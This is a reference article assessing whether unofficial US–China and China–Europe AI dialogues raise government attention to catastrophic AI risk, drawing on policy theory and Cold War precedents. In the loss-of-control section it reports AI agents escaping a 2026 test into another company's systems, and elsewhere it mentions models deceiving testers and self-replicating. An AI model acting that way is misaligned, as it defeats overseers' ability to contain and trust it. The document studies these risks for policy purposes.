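# Track 2 diplomacy as a way to raise government attention to catastrophic AI risk

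## What is Track 2 diplomacy, and what counts as government attention?

Track 2 diplomacy consists of unofficial meetings between scholars, scientists, former officials and other private people from different states, none of whom speaks for a government. Universities and think tanks organise most of these meetings, which are usually private. Their subjects range from nuclear disarmament to climate change, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a public-radio report of September 2026, and now include artificial intelligence (AI). Some organisers and funders of the AI meetings hope they will help governments notice sooner that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

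Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and William Davidson, a psychiatrist, introduced the term in print in 1981, in an article for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They called official dealings between governments "track one" and thought these were prone to posturing and worst-case assumptions. "Track two" was unofficial contact between people from hostile nations, who could be more open-minded because they had no position to defend. Montville and Davidson were mostly interested in the psychology of conflict, but the term now also covers more technical work, such as meetings where experts compare terminology.

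### The tracks, and the blurred line between them

Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 dialogues include no serving officials. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, adds that their purpose is to explore ideas that participants' governments "may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public". Track 1.5 dialogues are also unofficial, but serving officials attend, usually in a private capacity. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the web magazine China-US Focus both distinguish Track 1.5 from Track 2 by whether officials are present.

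People in a Track 2 dialogue may have close contacts in government. In their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) ask only that everyone understand that participants are speaking in a personal capacity.

That condition is hard to apply to Chinese participants. Scholars at state universities and think tanks in China generally need permission to join such a meeting, so their presence implies some official consent. Guest and colleagues expect them to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which hosts AI dialogues with both Americans and Europeans, also does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to its *China–Europe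 Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fu Ying, who called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, so few listeners will have thought she was speaking purely as a private individual.

A participant with these ties can pass an idea to a ministry fairly directly. But the participant may also be repeating what the ministry already thinks, in which case an encouraging remark at the meeting is not evidence that the meeting changed anything. The same imbalance existed during the Cold War, when Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences were closer to their government than the American scientists were to theirs.

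The American side is not fully separate from government either, because a government can use a meeting without sending anyone to it. Sarah Beran, once the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told the reporters of the KPBS piece that her colleagues floated ideas in Track 2 dialogues about how to resume military contacts with China, then took the results back into formal channels.

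CISS and its partner in the China–Europe dialogue, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, recommend inviting representatives of defence and foreign-policy institutions as observers. Their presence would also change the dialogue's label from Track 2 to Track 1.5, even if the existing participants stayed the same. It is sensible to label a meeting by who attends and to treat the participants' ties to government as a separate fact.

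### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research report by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, defines catastrophic harm as severe, irreversible or globally disruptive. Much of what AI policy deals with, including biased outputs and bad medical advice from a chatbot, does not meet that definition.

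Misuse is the easiest route to picture. For example, a terrorist group with little training could ask an AI model how to produce a toxin and get detailed instructions.

Military AI could cause a catastrophe by accident if a mistake started a war between nuclear powers. In one scenario that the China–Europe dialogue worked through, an AI system that advises military commanders misidentifies a civilian vessel. The countries involved have no agreed way to communicate about the incident, and it escalates. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has raised a related worry that one side may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

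Loss of control means that an AI system acts against or outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. During a test in 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commentary on the CISS website cites reports that an openly available Chinese model helped bring the incident under control. The damage was limited, but in a catastrophic version the AI systems would be more capable and nobody would be able to contain them.

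The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both AI "safety" (preventing accidents and misuse) and AI "security" (protecting AI systems from attack), as Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows the field, notes in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Several Chinese industry associations had set up projects on the subject by then, but Concordia AI found that they worked mainly on content and data security. Counting how often Chinese officials use the phrase would therefore overstate how often they mean catastrophic risk.

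### Issue salience

Issue salience is the amount of attention that decision-makers give a problem compared with other problems. The comparison matters because officials have limited time, and time spent on runaway AI leaves less for issues such as tariffs or Taiwan. R. David Edelman, a former American official, says in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the think tank Brookings, that people in government lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies.

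Salience is different from belief. An official may be quite sure that AI could help someone build a biological weapon and still never spend time on the risk, because nobody asks about it and other issues are more urgent.

Government attention also differs from agreement. Washington and Beijing have given US chip export controls a great deal of attention while agreeing on almost nothing about them. People can also agree that something matters without expecting governments to make progress on it. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and people now active in Track 2 work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for official US–China talks on AI safety. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk and fixing weaknesses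 in open-source software.

Attention also doesn't guarantee action. American and Chinese officials spent a day discussing AI in Geneva in 2024, but Ryan Hass, who hosted Edelman on the podcast, calls the result "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

Governments can pay attention to AI without paying attention to catastrophic AI risk. Edelman rightly finds it remarkable that AI is among the top five issues when the American and Chinese presidents meet, but they can discuss AI at length and cover only chips, jobs and stolen trade secrets. According to KPBS, American officials tend to raise cyber vulnerabilities and possible loss of control, while the Chinese side thinks about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. Only some of these concerns relate to catastrophic risk.

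### A scale of attention

The five-step scale below is original to this reference and is meant only for sorting evidence. It is not an established scale in political science. The Chinese examples come from *The State of AI Safety in China*.

1. An official has heard of the problem. The evidence is usually testimony, such as an interview or an account of a briefing. A report handed over at a conference does not qualify, since it may have gone unread.
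2. A government assigns staff to the problem. Britain and the United States did so when they launched AI safety institutes, bodies that study the risks of advanced models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Chinese network, founded in February 2025, that presents itself as their counterpart.
3. The problem appears in speeches or documents. At Davos in January 2024 Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross.
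4. The problem is on the agenda of leaders or of official talks. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to set up a dialogue on AI, and the American summary of their meeting mentioned the risks of advanced systems.
5. Money or rules follow. China's national science foundation opened a call worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in which two of the six research directions concerned the safety and alignment of large models, alignment being the work of making a model's behaviour match human intentions.

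Governments do not always go through these steps in order, because a leader can announce a topic before staff have worked out what the announcement means. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue, which put the subject at step 4. Four months later, Kimmel found few details of the planned talks.

Some evidence also seems to belong on a higher step than it does. In February 2024 China completed its first national standard on the security of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It mentions long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but contains no concrete measures against any of them, although it sets numerical tests for the content of training data. A standard would normally count as a rule, but on catastrophic risk this one is evidence for step 3.

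Step 5 can also mislead, because a written rule may not work when officials need it. During the spy-balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel expects that an AI hotline could fail in the same way.

### Who is talking, and how many dialogues there are

The AI dialogues between China and the West differ greatly in how much outsiders can see. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which prominent AI scientists convene, are among the most open and have produced joint public declarations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records a dialogue that was partly open. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for the eighth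 time in October 2025. They talked off the record, but the organisers, the National Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund, published the consensus text and a list of delegates.

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four China–Europe meetings on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, and a public summary was published in April 2026. Participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run a US–China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. One of its few visible products is a bilateral glossary of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts the glossary as part of the infrastructure of research cooperation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, includes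 AI in a wider dialogue on economics.

One reason to keep such meetings private is that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus for publication, according to Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who attended several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. But privacy also means that outsiders can seldom check whether officials learned anything from a dialogue, or what they learned.

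By contrast, the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing in August 2026, covered AI as one of several topics. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among the participants, along with the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation, on the American side. China's state broadcaster reported the event, so it was not secret even though officials took part.

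In May 2024, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries that focused on AI and had taken place since 2022. It seems to have counted series rather than single meetings, since it treated the International Dialogues on AI Safety as one dialogue even though it had met twice. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Only two of the eight AI dialogues dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and certain narrower systems with dangerous uses. Most participants in the AI dialogues were experts in foreign policy or military affairs. There were fewer scientists, industry representatives and specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity, which suggests that many participants knew whom to contact in government but few could explain how a catastrophe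 would unfold.

The latest count is 12 dialogues, which Kimmel attributed to Concordia AI in September 2026. He gives no counting rule and calls all 12 "Track IIs", whereas the earlier count of eight included Track 1.5. The increase may reflect new dialogues, a longer period or a different definition. Kimmel's number may come from a new edition of Concordia AI's report, which Concordia AI announced in July 2026 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The number of dialogues that deal mainly with frontier safety would matter more for catastrophic risk, but it can't be determined from the total.

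ITU reports that consensus statements from Track 2 dialogues "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". "Informed" could mean that a negotiator changed the agenda after reading a statement, or only that negotiators had a copy. The more specific claim examined here is that unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts lead governments to give catastrophic AI risk more attention, and sooner, than they otherwise would. The dialogues are supposed to do this through public statements, private briefings and personal ties to officials.

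## How could talks among outsiders change what governments attend to?

Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, has funded several unofficial dialogues. Its report *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Christian Ruhl, lists seven ways such dialogues might work. They can exchange information and build trust, solve technical problems on behalf of governments, train experts whom governments later hire, support official talks, keep contact going through changes of government, carry messages in a crisis, and raise the salience of a problem. Ruhl considers the last of these the strongest theory and the least discussed in published writing.

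Ruhl has an interest in the answer because Founders Pledge funds and recommends this kind of work. It made or advised on a $100,000 grant to the Brookings dialogue on AI, and it recommends donations to FAR.AI, the umbrella organisation for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2025 it also supported a Northeast Asian dialogue on AI governance at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ruhl's evidence includes interviews with dialogue organisers and participants, who have their own reasons to think well of dialogues. He acknowledges that he has only partly validated the theories and has not tried to rank them by importance, which is hard to reconcile with calling one of them the strongest.

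### From the meeting room to an official's desk

The argument is that diplomats and bureaucrats mostly react to events, so urgent work crowds out important work, and many of them lack the technical knowledge to recognise a new danger. Academics, retired officials and donors have more time to think about threats that are several years away.

Ruhl imagines scientists who realise that a new technology will soon help weapons of mass destruction spread, and that only rules covering the major powers would prevent it. They could lobby their own government and hope colleagues abroad do the same. At a dialogue, they could explain the problem to well-connected people from several countries at once.

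Those people can then raise the problem at home by signing a public statement, briefing officials in private, or mentioning it to a friend in government. Ruhl even suggests recruiting personal friends of the president. This is why he emphasizes convening power so heavily. He also thinks that an impressive venue and a selective guest list give the subject an air of authority, and that a short route to decision-makers leaves fewer chances for someone to garble the message.

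The message can still get lost each time someone passes it on. A former minister may come home unconvinced, or she may be convinced and still use her next half-hour with the current minister to discuss something else, because access to senior people is scarce and participants have their own priorities. Ruhl explains well how a participant could raise AI risk, but says less about why she would choose it over her other priorities.

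Ruhl also argues that a statement signed by experts from both sides, such as the one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, eases two fears that a warning from one side can raise. Officials who hear about a danger only from their own scientists may worry that acting on it will let a rival get ahead. If the warning comes from the rival's scientists, they may suspect a trick to slow them down. A joint statement probably helps more with the suspicion of a trick, since a Chinese official can see respected Chinese names under the text. The fear of falling behind is harder to remove, because the signatures show only that scientists in both countries are worried and don't commit either government to anything.

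Dialogues may also reach governments that donors can't otherwise reach. An American donor who wants the US government to notice a problem can pay a think tank to work on it. In China, the law restricts the use of philanthropic money, a Western grant may look like an influence operation, and few foreign donors understand Chinese policymaking. A dialogue avoids some of these obstacles because the Chinese participants already have ties to the party-state.

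Ruhl's main precedent is the Soviet Union. According to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, centralised power there helped new ideas prevail once they had the general secretary's support. Whether China works the same way is, for Ruhl, a major uncertainty. Centralisation could also hurt, since an idea that fails to interest the few people at the top has no other route to adoption. Officials may dismiss AI risk as a foreign idea, so Ruhl would prefer funders from neutral countries and organisers who ask the other side what it thinks.

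Finally, Ruhl argues that if one side's experts keep bringing long reports on AI misuse and the other side's experts bring nothing, embarrassment may lead the unprepared side to start its own research before the next meeting. Ruhl gives no example, but one would be fairly easy to recognise, because the new project would begin after a meeting and cover a subject the other side had raised. A university project could lead to government attention if the researchers have to ask a ministry for money or staff.

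### Kingdon: why officials notice some problems and not others

Researchers still use political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of US federal policymaking to explain government attention. Kingdon defined an agenda as the list of subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention" at a given time (quoted in the textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). This is close to what issue salience means in this report.

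Kingdon described three "streams" that flow more or less independently: problems, policy proposals, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A government is likely to adopt a policy only when the three come together during a brief "policy window". According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis or accident can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who work across policy and politics to promote an idea. With AI, the problem might be an accident involving an autonomous system, the proposal might be a draft agreement on reporting such accidents, and the politics might be an upcoming summit where governments need something to announce.

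*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) supports Ruhl's starting point, drawing on three decades of studies based on Kingdon's approach. Policymakers have to ignore most problems, and what they notice depends more on their beliefs and other people's skill at persuasion than on a problem's size. The scale of a catastrophic risk is therefore not enough to get their attention.

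The same research suggests that a stack of technical reports may not win officials' attention. Cairney warns that bombarding policymakers with information can even reduce it. He distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, where people can understand the same problem in several ways. Evidence reduces uncertainty, but officials will not ask for it until someone has settled what kind of problem they face. Campaigners against smoking had strong science, but they also talked about harm to children, calculated the economic costs and called smoking an epidemic.

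How people describe a problem also affects who deals with it. Tobacco goes to the health department if it is described as an epidemic, and to the trade or finance department if it is described as a valuable commodity. Similarly, dialogue participants who describe loss of control of AI as a possible military accident might quickly interest a defence ministry, but the ministry could then look only at the part of the problem that involves weapons.

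Timing is a bigger difficulty. Kingdon found that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", so people must prepare their proposals in advance and wait. He compared those in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. If he is right, AI dialogues should have little visible effect for years, then suddenly gain influence after an accident, an election or a summit, when officials take up a proposal that a dialogue has already worked out.

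That would be valuable, but Ruhl wants dialogues to alert governments before events do. In Kingdon's account, outsiders in a system as large as the American one mostly influence what a government does about an issue after something else has drawn its attention. If a dialogue's draft agreement suddenly became popular after an accident, the dialogue could be credited with the draft, but hardly with the interest in AI accidents.

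Kingdon's theory may understate how much individuals can influence policy in smaller settings. Cairney cites a $100,000 emergency-management policy in a Canadian municipality and healthcare reform in London as cases where individuals influenced problems, proposals and politics together. A small office within a foreign ministry might work in a similar way. China may also differ. Zhu's 2008 study of a Chinese case, which Cairney discusses, suggests that a politically acceptable proposal can attract attention there because the bureaucracy has no routine way to handle it. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check whether lessons from Washington hold in Beijing before applying them.

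Even when a policy window leads governments to adopt an idea, very little may come of it. British governments enthusiastically adopted the idea of "prevention" in public services, meaning earlier intervention in people's lives, without settling what it required. Two presidents could similarly agree that AI must stay under human control and leave their staff unsure what that requires.

### Haas: when officials turn to experts

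Kingdon's theory concerns competition for attention. Peter Haas, another political scientist, asked how experts shape what governments want when the subject is too technical for officials to judge. Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

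- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

When officials face a problem whose consequences they can't estimate, such as a thinning ozone layer, they turn to a network of experts. The experts explain the problem's causes and effects and help officials decide where their country's interests lie. If members of the network then gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of how those institutions routinely work. When this happens in several countries, governments may start to behave alike because they have taken similar advice.

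This fits Ruhl's hopes for dialogues well. An AI scientist who explains how a model might deceive its testers supplies the kind of knowledge Haas had in mind. The theory also predicts that the effect will be strongest where officials are unsure, the experts agree with each other, and some experts hold government posts. Ruhl expects some participants to enter government, which would be slow but could matter more than any single briefing.

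But many AI dialogues do not bring together an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Most participants in the dialogues that Concordia AI counted in 2024 were foreign-policy or military specialists, who may all want to avoid war without sharing a view of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closer, since their participants are mostly scientists who have signed common declarations. Yet other AI researchers may disagree with them, and an official who hears experts disagree can choose the more convenient view.

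Haas's experts also depend on demand from officials, who consult them because they already know they have a problem they don't understand. An official who has never thought about loss of control has no reason to call anyone. Experts can sometimes create the demand themselves, and several articles in the special issue trace how experts framed a subject before negotiations began. But G. John Ikenberry's study of post-war economic planning, in the same issue, suggested that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. AI is far from meeting that condition, because Washington and Beijing are competing over it.

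The evidence for the theory is also narrower than its reputation suggests. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticised most of the research for concentrating on groups of scientists and studying single cases. Researchers who study single cases tend to pick networks that had some visible influence, so the literature doesn't show how often a network of worried experts has none.

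### Hall and Deardorff: doing officials' work for them

Ruhl's phrase "diplomatic subsidy" comes from research on American lobbying. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) sought to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them and so don't need persuading. They proposed that lobbyists mainly provide free labour, including policy analysis, political intelligence and material for speeches. Legislators have limited time and care about several issues, so the help lets them do more for a cause they already support. In economic terms, lobbying changes a legislator's budget without changing her preferences.

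A dialogue can do the same for diplomats. Participants can agree on definitions, compare legal interpretations and work out the details of a possible agreement, work that officials would otherwise have to do themselves. Ruhl uses "diplomatic subsidy" mainly for this kind of problem-solving and lists raising salience separately. A subsidy does not necessarily increase attention.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an official has 100 working hours and always devotes a tenth of her capacity, or 10 hours, to catastrophic AI risk. If a dialogue does 5 hours of that work for her, she has the equivalent of 105 hours. A tenth of that is 10.5 hours, so she only needs to supply 5.5 herself. The total work on AI risk rises by half an hour, but her own time on it falls by 4.5 hours, which she now spends on other issues, such as tariffs or Taiwan.

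Hall and Deardorff describe the same diversion among legislators. They think it is usually smaller than in this example because most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in that the legislator has to contribute staff time to use the help. If the dialogue added an hour of work for each of the official's 10 hours on AI, AI would get 20 hours. But an official who spends no time on AI risk would get no match.

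The subsidy theory implies that a dialogue should help officials who already worry about AI and do little for those who don't, who are the ones Ruhl wants to alert. This is the theory's main weakness as support for using dialogues to raise salience. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, and that lobbying uncommitted legislators will not make them more active. They expect lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Foreign ministry officials rarely face anything like a public vote, so this exception would rarely apply to them.

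However, allies in the legislature can sometimes alert an agency. Lobbyists give sympathetic legislators the information they need to win over undecided colleagues, and Hall and Miler later extended this subsidy model to legislators who oversee government agencies. With a lobbyist's help, a legislator can draw an agency's attention to issues it might prefer to avoid. By making the effort to intervene, the legislator also warns the agency that an investigation or sanctions could follow. A dialogue participant could therefore brief a sympathetic senator, who would question the department that had ignored the problem. This is much more promising in Washington than in Beijing, where the legislature has little independence.

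Public opinion is another way around the problem. Hall and Deardorff give the example of parents who learn how air pollution affects children with asthma. Their concern makes legislators who support clean air work harder, makes opponents less active, and may win over undecided ones. A scientists' statement on AI could have a similar effect, but only if it reaches voters as well as specialists, and voters care about it.

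### Kelman and Çuhadar: getting ideas out of the room

A discussion among outsiders changes nothing in government until someone passes it on. Researchers call this step transfer and have studied it mostly in peace processes. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, led private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Founders Pledge, citing a book by Peter Jones, Kelman thought such workshops could prepare potential negotiators, provide ideas for negotiations, and help make negotiations politically possible.

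Two of Kelman's three contributions should leave evidence. If the workshops prepare negotiators, participants should later appear in official delegations, and if they provide ideas, wording from the meetings should appear in official papers. The third, a change in the political environment, is much harder to detect, and unfortunately it is the closest of the three to raising government attention.

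In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009), Esra Çuhadar tried to study transfer more systematically by comparing four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. Çuhadar examined what the initiatives contributed to negotiations and how their organisers tried to pass those contributions on. The comparison is useful because it separates the quality of a meeting from what happens to its results afterwards.

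*Oslo and Its Aftermath*, by Çuhadar and Dayton, also describes practitioners' attempt to work out which of their methods had succeeded. The practitioners had shared theories about the conditions that help ideas reach politicians, but Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that these theories "have yet to be validated". They also found that practitioners did little strategic planning for transfer. Both findings are awkward for funders whose theory of change depends on transfer, since someone has to plan the transfer and there has to be a way to tell whether it happened.

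Other researchers have found the same gap. De Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, note that researchers have rarely studied the effectiveness of Israeli–Palestinian Track 2 meetings, and their own evidence comes from the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz 2023) covers effective transfer and the obstacles to it in the wars in Yemen and Syria, and includes an appendix on the methodological problems of tracking transfer. Participants can report what they told an official but often can't know what the official did afterward.

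Peace processes are also a limited guide to AI because the leaders involved are already paying attention to the conflict. Israeli and Palestinian leaders knew that Jerusalem mattered, and the workshops offered ideas about what to do. Someone briefing a minister on catastrophic AI risk may first have to persuade her that the subject deserves a meeting. Research on transfer offers little guidance on that earlier step.

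In the summary of his Founders Pledge report, *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, Ruhl still recommends against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking. He wants funders to check how each organiser plans to reach officials. Suitable plans include briefings, policy roundtables and trips to Washington.

Ideas from these talks may reach governments without anyone planning it. A participant in a US–China dialogue on AI and biological risks told the news site DefenseScoop that he assumed someone on the other side was collecting information on the Americans. He said he didn't mind, because an intelligence report would deliver the Americans' message faster. It might, but an intelligence officer could be more interested in why the Americans were so worried about AI than in whether they were right.

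### What a session costs, and what it might buy

Ruhl says a dialogue session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, including the venue and the briefings before and after it. He thinks this compares well with research projects, roundtables and opinion articles that try to reach the same officials less directly, but he gives no figures for those alternatives. He also defends paying for business-class flights and good hotels, since senior people may not come without them and often speak more frankly over dinner than in formal sessions.

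The price of one session can understate the cost of the talks, because Ruhl also argues that trust develops when the same people meet repeatedly. Five sessions at $200,000 each would cost $1 million. More importantly, nobody can judge whether a session is worth its price without estimating how likely it is to change what a government attends to.

The following calculation shows how such an estimate would work. Apart from the session costs, which fall within Ruhl's range, every number is invented. Take one session that costs $200,000 and follow one participant home. Suppose that:

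- the chance that she briefs an official is 0.6
- the chance that this official has real influence over the agenda is 0.4
- the chance that an influential official, once briefed, raises the issue is 0.2
- the chance that nobody would have raised it anyway is 0.3

Each chance is conditional on the previous steps succeeding, so the chances can be multiplied: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0144. The session has a 1.44 per cent chance of causing an agenda change that would not otherwise have happened. Dividing $200,000 by 0.0144 gives about $14 million per change.

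Suppose that AI is already prominent and other people are likely to raise the risk soon, so the last number is 0.05 instead of 0.3. The chance falls to 0.24 per cent and the cost rises to about $83 million, although nothing about the meeting has changed. Ruhl wrote his report as the first official US–China talks on AI were starting. By 2026 AI was among the top subjects when the two presidents met, so the risk may now be more likely to come up without a Track 2 session.

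The calculation may also underestimate the chance of success, because a dialogue has more than one participant. If ten participants each had the same independent 0.048 chance of getting an influential official to raise the issue, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰, or about 39 per cent. With the original 0.3 for the last step, the cost falls to about $1.7 million. The chances are unlikely to be truly independent, though, since the participants may brief the same few officials, who will all be busy during the same crisis.

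| Assumption | Chance of an agenda change due to the session | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One participant, $200,000 session | 1.44% | $14 million |
| Same, but the session costs $100,000 | 1.44% | $7 million |
| Same, but the session costs $300,000 | 1.44% | $21 million |
| $200,000 session, issue very likely to come up anyway | 0.24% | $83 million |
| $200,000 session, ten independent participants | 11.7% | $1.7 million |

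The result varies by a factor of three across Ruhl's price range, but by a factor of almost fifty across reasonable values for the other numbers, and nobody has measured any of those for AI dialogues. Many donors would consider $1.7 million a low price for a government's attention to a possible catastrophe, but they might prefer to hire lobbyists if the price were $83 million.

Some of the numbers would be easy to improve. Organisers could ask participants six months later whom they had briefed, and replace the 0.6 with an actual count. The last number is the hardest to improve, because nobody can rerun a year of politics without the dialogue. Studies in Haas's special issue used the nearest substitute, comparing policymakers in countries where experts were active with those in countries where they were not. Funders could similarly compare governments whose experts attended AI dialogues with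 those whose experts did not, though governments that send experts may already have been interested.

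## What did earlier unofficial dialogues achieve?

Some older dialogues lasted long enough for historians to study their effects. The best known are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of the danger of nuclear war. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference, which about thirty scientists attended in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences and their co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

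Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several arms control treaties and describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar effort. But a dialogue can influence a treaty without having made governments pay attention to the problem, because officials may have worried about it for years and needed help only with a solution.

### The 1963 test ban

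American, British and Soviet officials had been negotiating over a nuclear test ban since 1958. Protests against radioactive fallout, in the United States and abroad, had helped push the Eisenhower administration towards the idea. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators also worried about their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. On this report's scale of attention, the test ban was already at step 4.

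The negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Seismic instruments can detect an underground explosion from far away, but the signal may look like a small earthquake. The Americans and the British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events, and the Soviet government wanted as few visits as possible.

Scientific advisers did not resolve the dispute. According to Physics Today, a magazine for physicists, they interpreted the same data along national lines. The Americans emphasised the limits of any monitoring system, while the Soviet scientists defended their government's claim that monitoring would work.

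In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists who attended that year's Pugwash conference proposed placing sealed, unmanned seismic stations, called "black boxes", inside each country to record ground movements. The seal would make it harder for the host government to tamper with the record, and fewer foreign inspectors would need to enter the country.

The proposal quickly reached senior politicians. According to Hansard (1962), the record of British parliamentary debates, the prime minister told the House of Commons in November that the idea had limitations but deserved careful consideration. By mid-December the Soviet government was offering to accept three black boxes on its territory and to let international staff visit them. A British minister replied that the boxes would help but could not identify every seismic event, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

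This is a good example of transfer, because the idea appeared first among scientists and then in a government's negotiating position. The idea's origin is less clear. Soviet participants were close to their government, so they may have had some official encouragement before they put their names to the proposal.

The black boxes narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. The United States reduced its demand to ten inspections a year and then to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept only three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. American officials feared that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons. They were willing to consider black boxes as a supplement to inspections, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev favoured them as a way out of the impasse.

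The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but the governments left out underground tests (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Nobody ever used the black boxes for the purpose the Pugwash scientists intended.

Even so, two senior American officials thought Pugwash had got the deadlocked talks moving again, according to Founders Pledge. They were Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and Wiesner, who advised President Kennedy on science. Praise from officials is better evidence than praise from participants, and a partial solution could plausibly have kept both sides negotiating. But the final treaty avoided the problem that the boxes were meant to solve, so it is hard to argue that the treaty depended on them.

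The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is an obvious rival explanation for the treaty. It had just brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and their frightened leaders had a strong reason to agree on something. Even Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, which is sympathetic to the conferences, describes the treaty as "hastily arranged" in the wake of the crisis.

The test ban is therefore weak evidence that unofficial dialogues raise government attention. Pugwash scientists did some useful work for officials who already cared about the problem, so their work fits the idea of a diplomatic subsidy much better.

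### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a more promising case because the scientists had to change how Soviet leaders understood a weapon. Anti-ballistic missiles intercept incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each superpower only two sites for them, one around its capital and one around a launch site for long-range missiles, so neither could defend its whole territory. The two governments later reduced the limit to one site each.

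American scientists argued for banning missile defence because it would speed up the arms race and make war more likely in a crisis. As an invented example, suppose each side has 100 missiles and a defence that can stop 20. If one side launches everything, 80 missiles get through. But if the other side strikes first and destroys 80 missiles on the ground, its defence can stop all 20 left for retaliation, so each side has a reason to shoot first. Even without a crisis, each side can restore its original threat by building 20 more missiles, so both arsenals grow.

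*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces nuclear arms control to an epistemic community of American experts working in the United States, a network of the kind Haas described. Its members included physicists, economists and strategists, and some had official positions. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had earlier directed the staff of a government study of civil defence and nuclear strategy, which convinced him that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war was not feasible.

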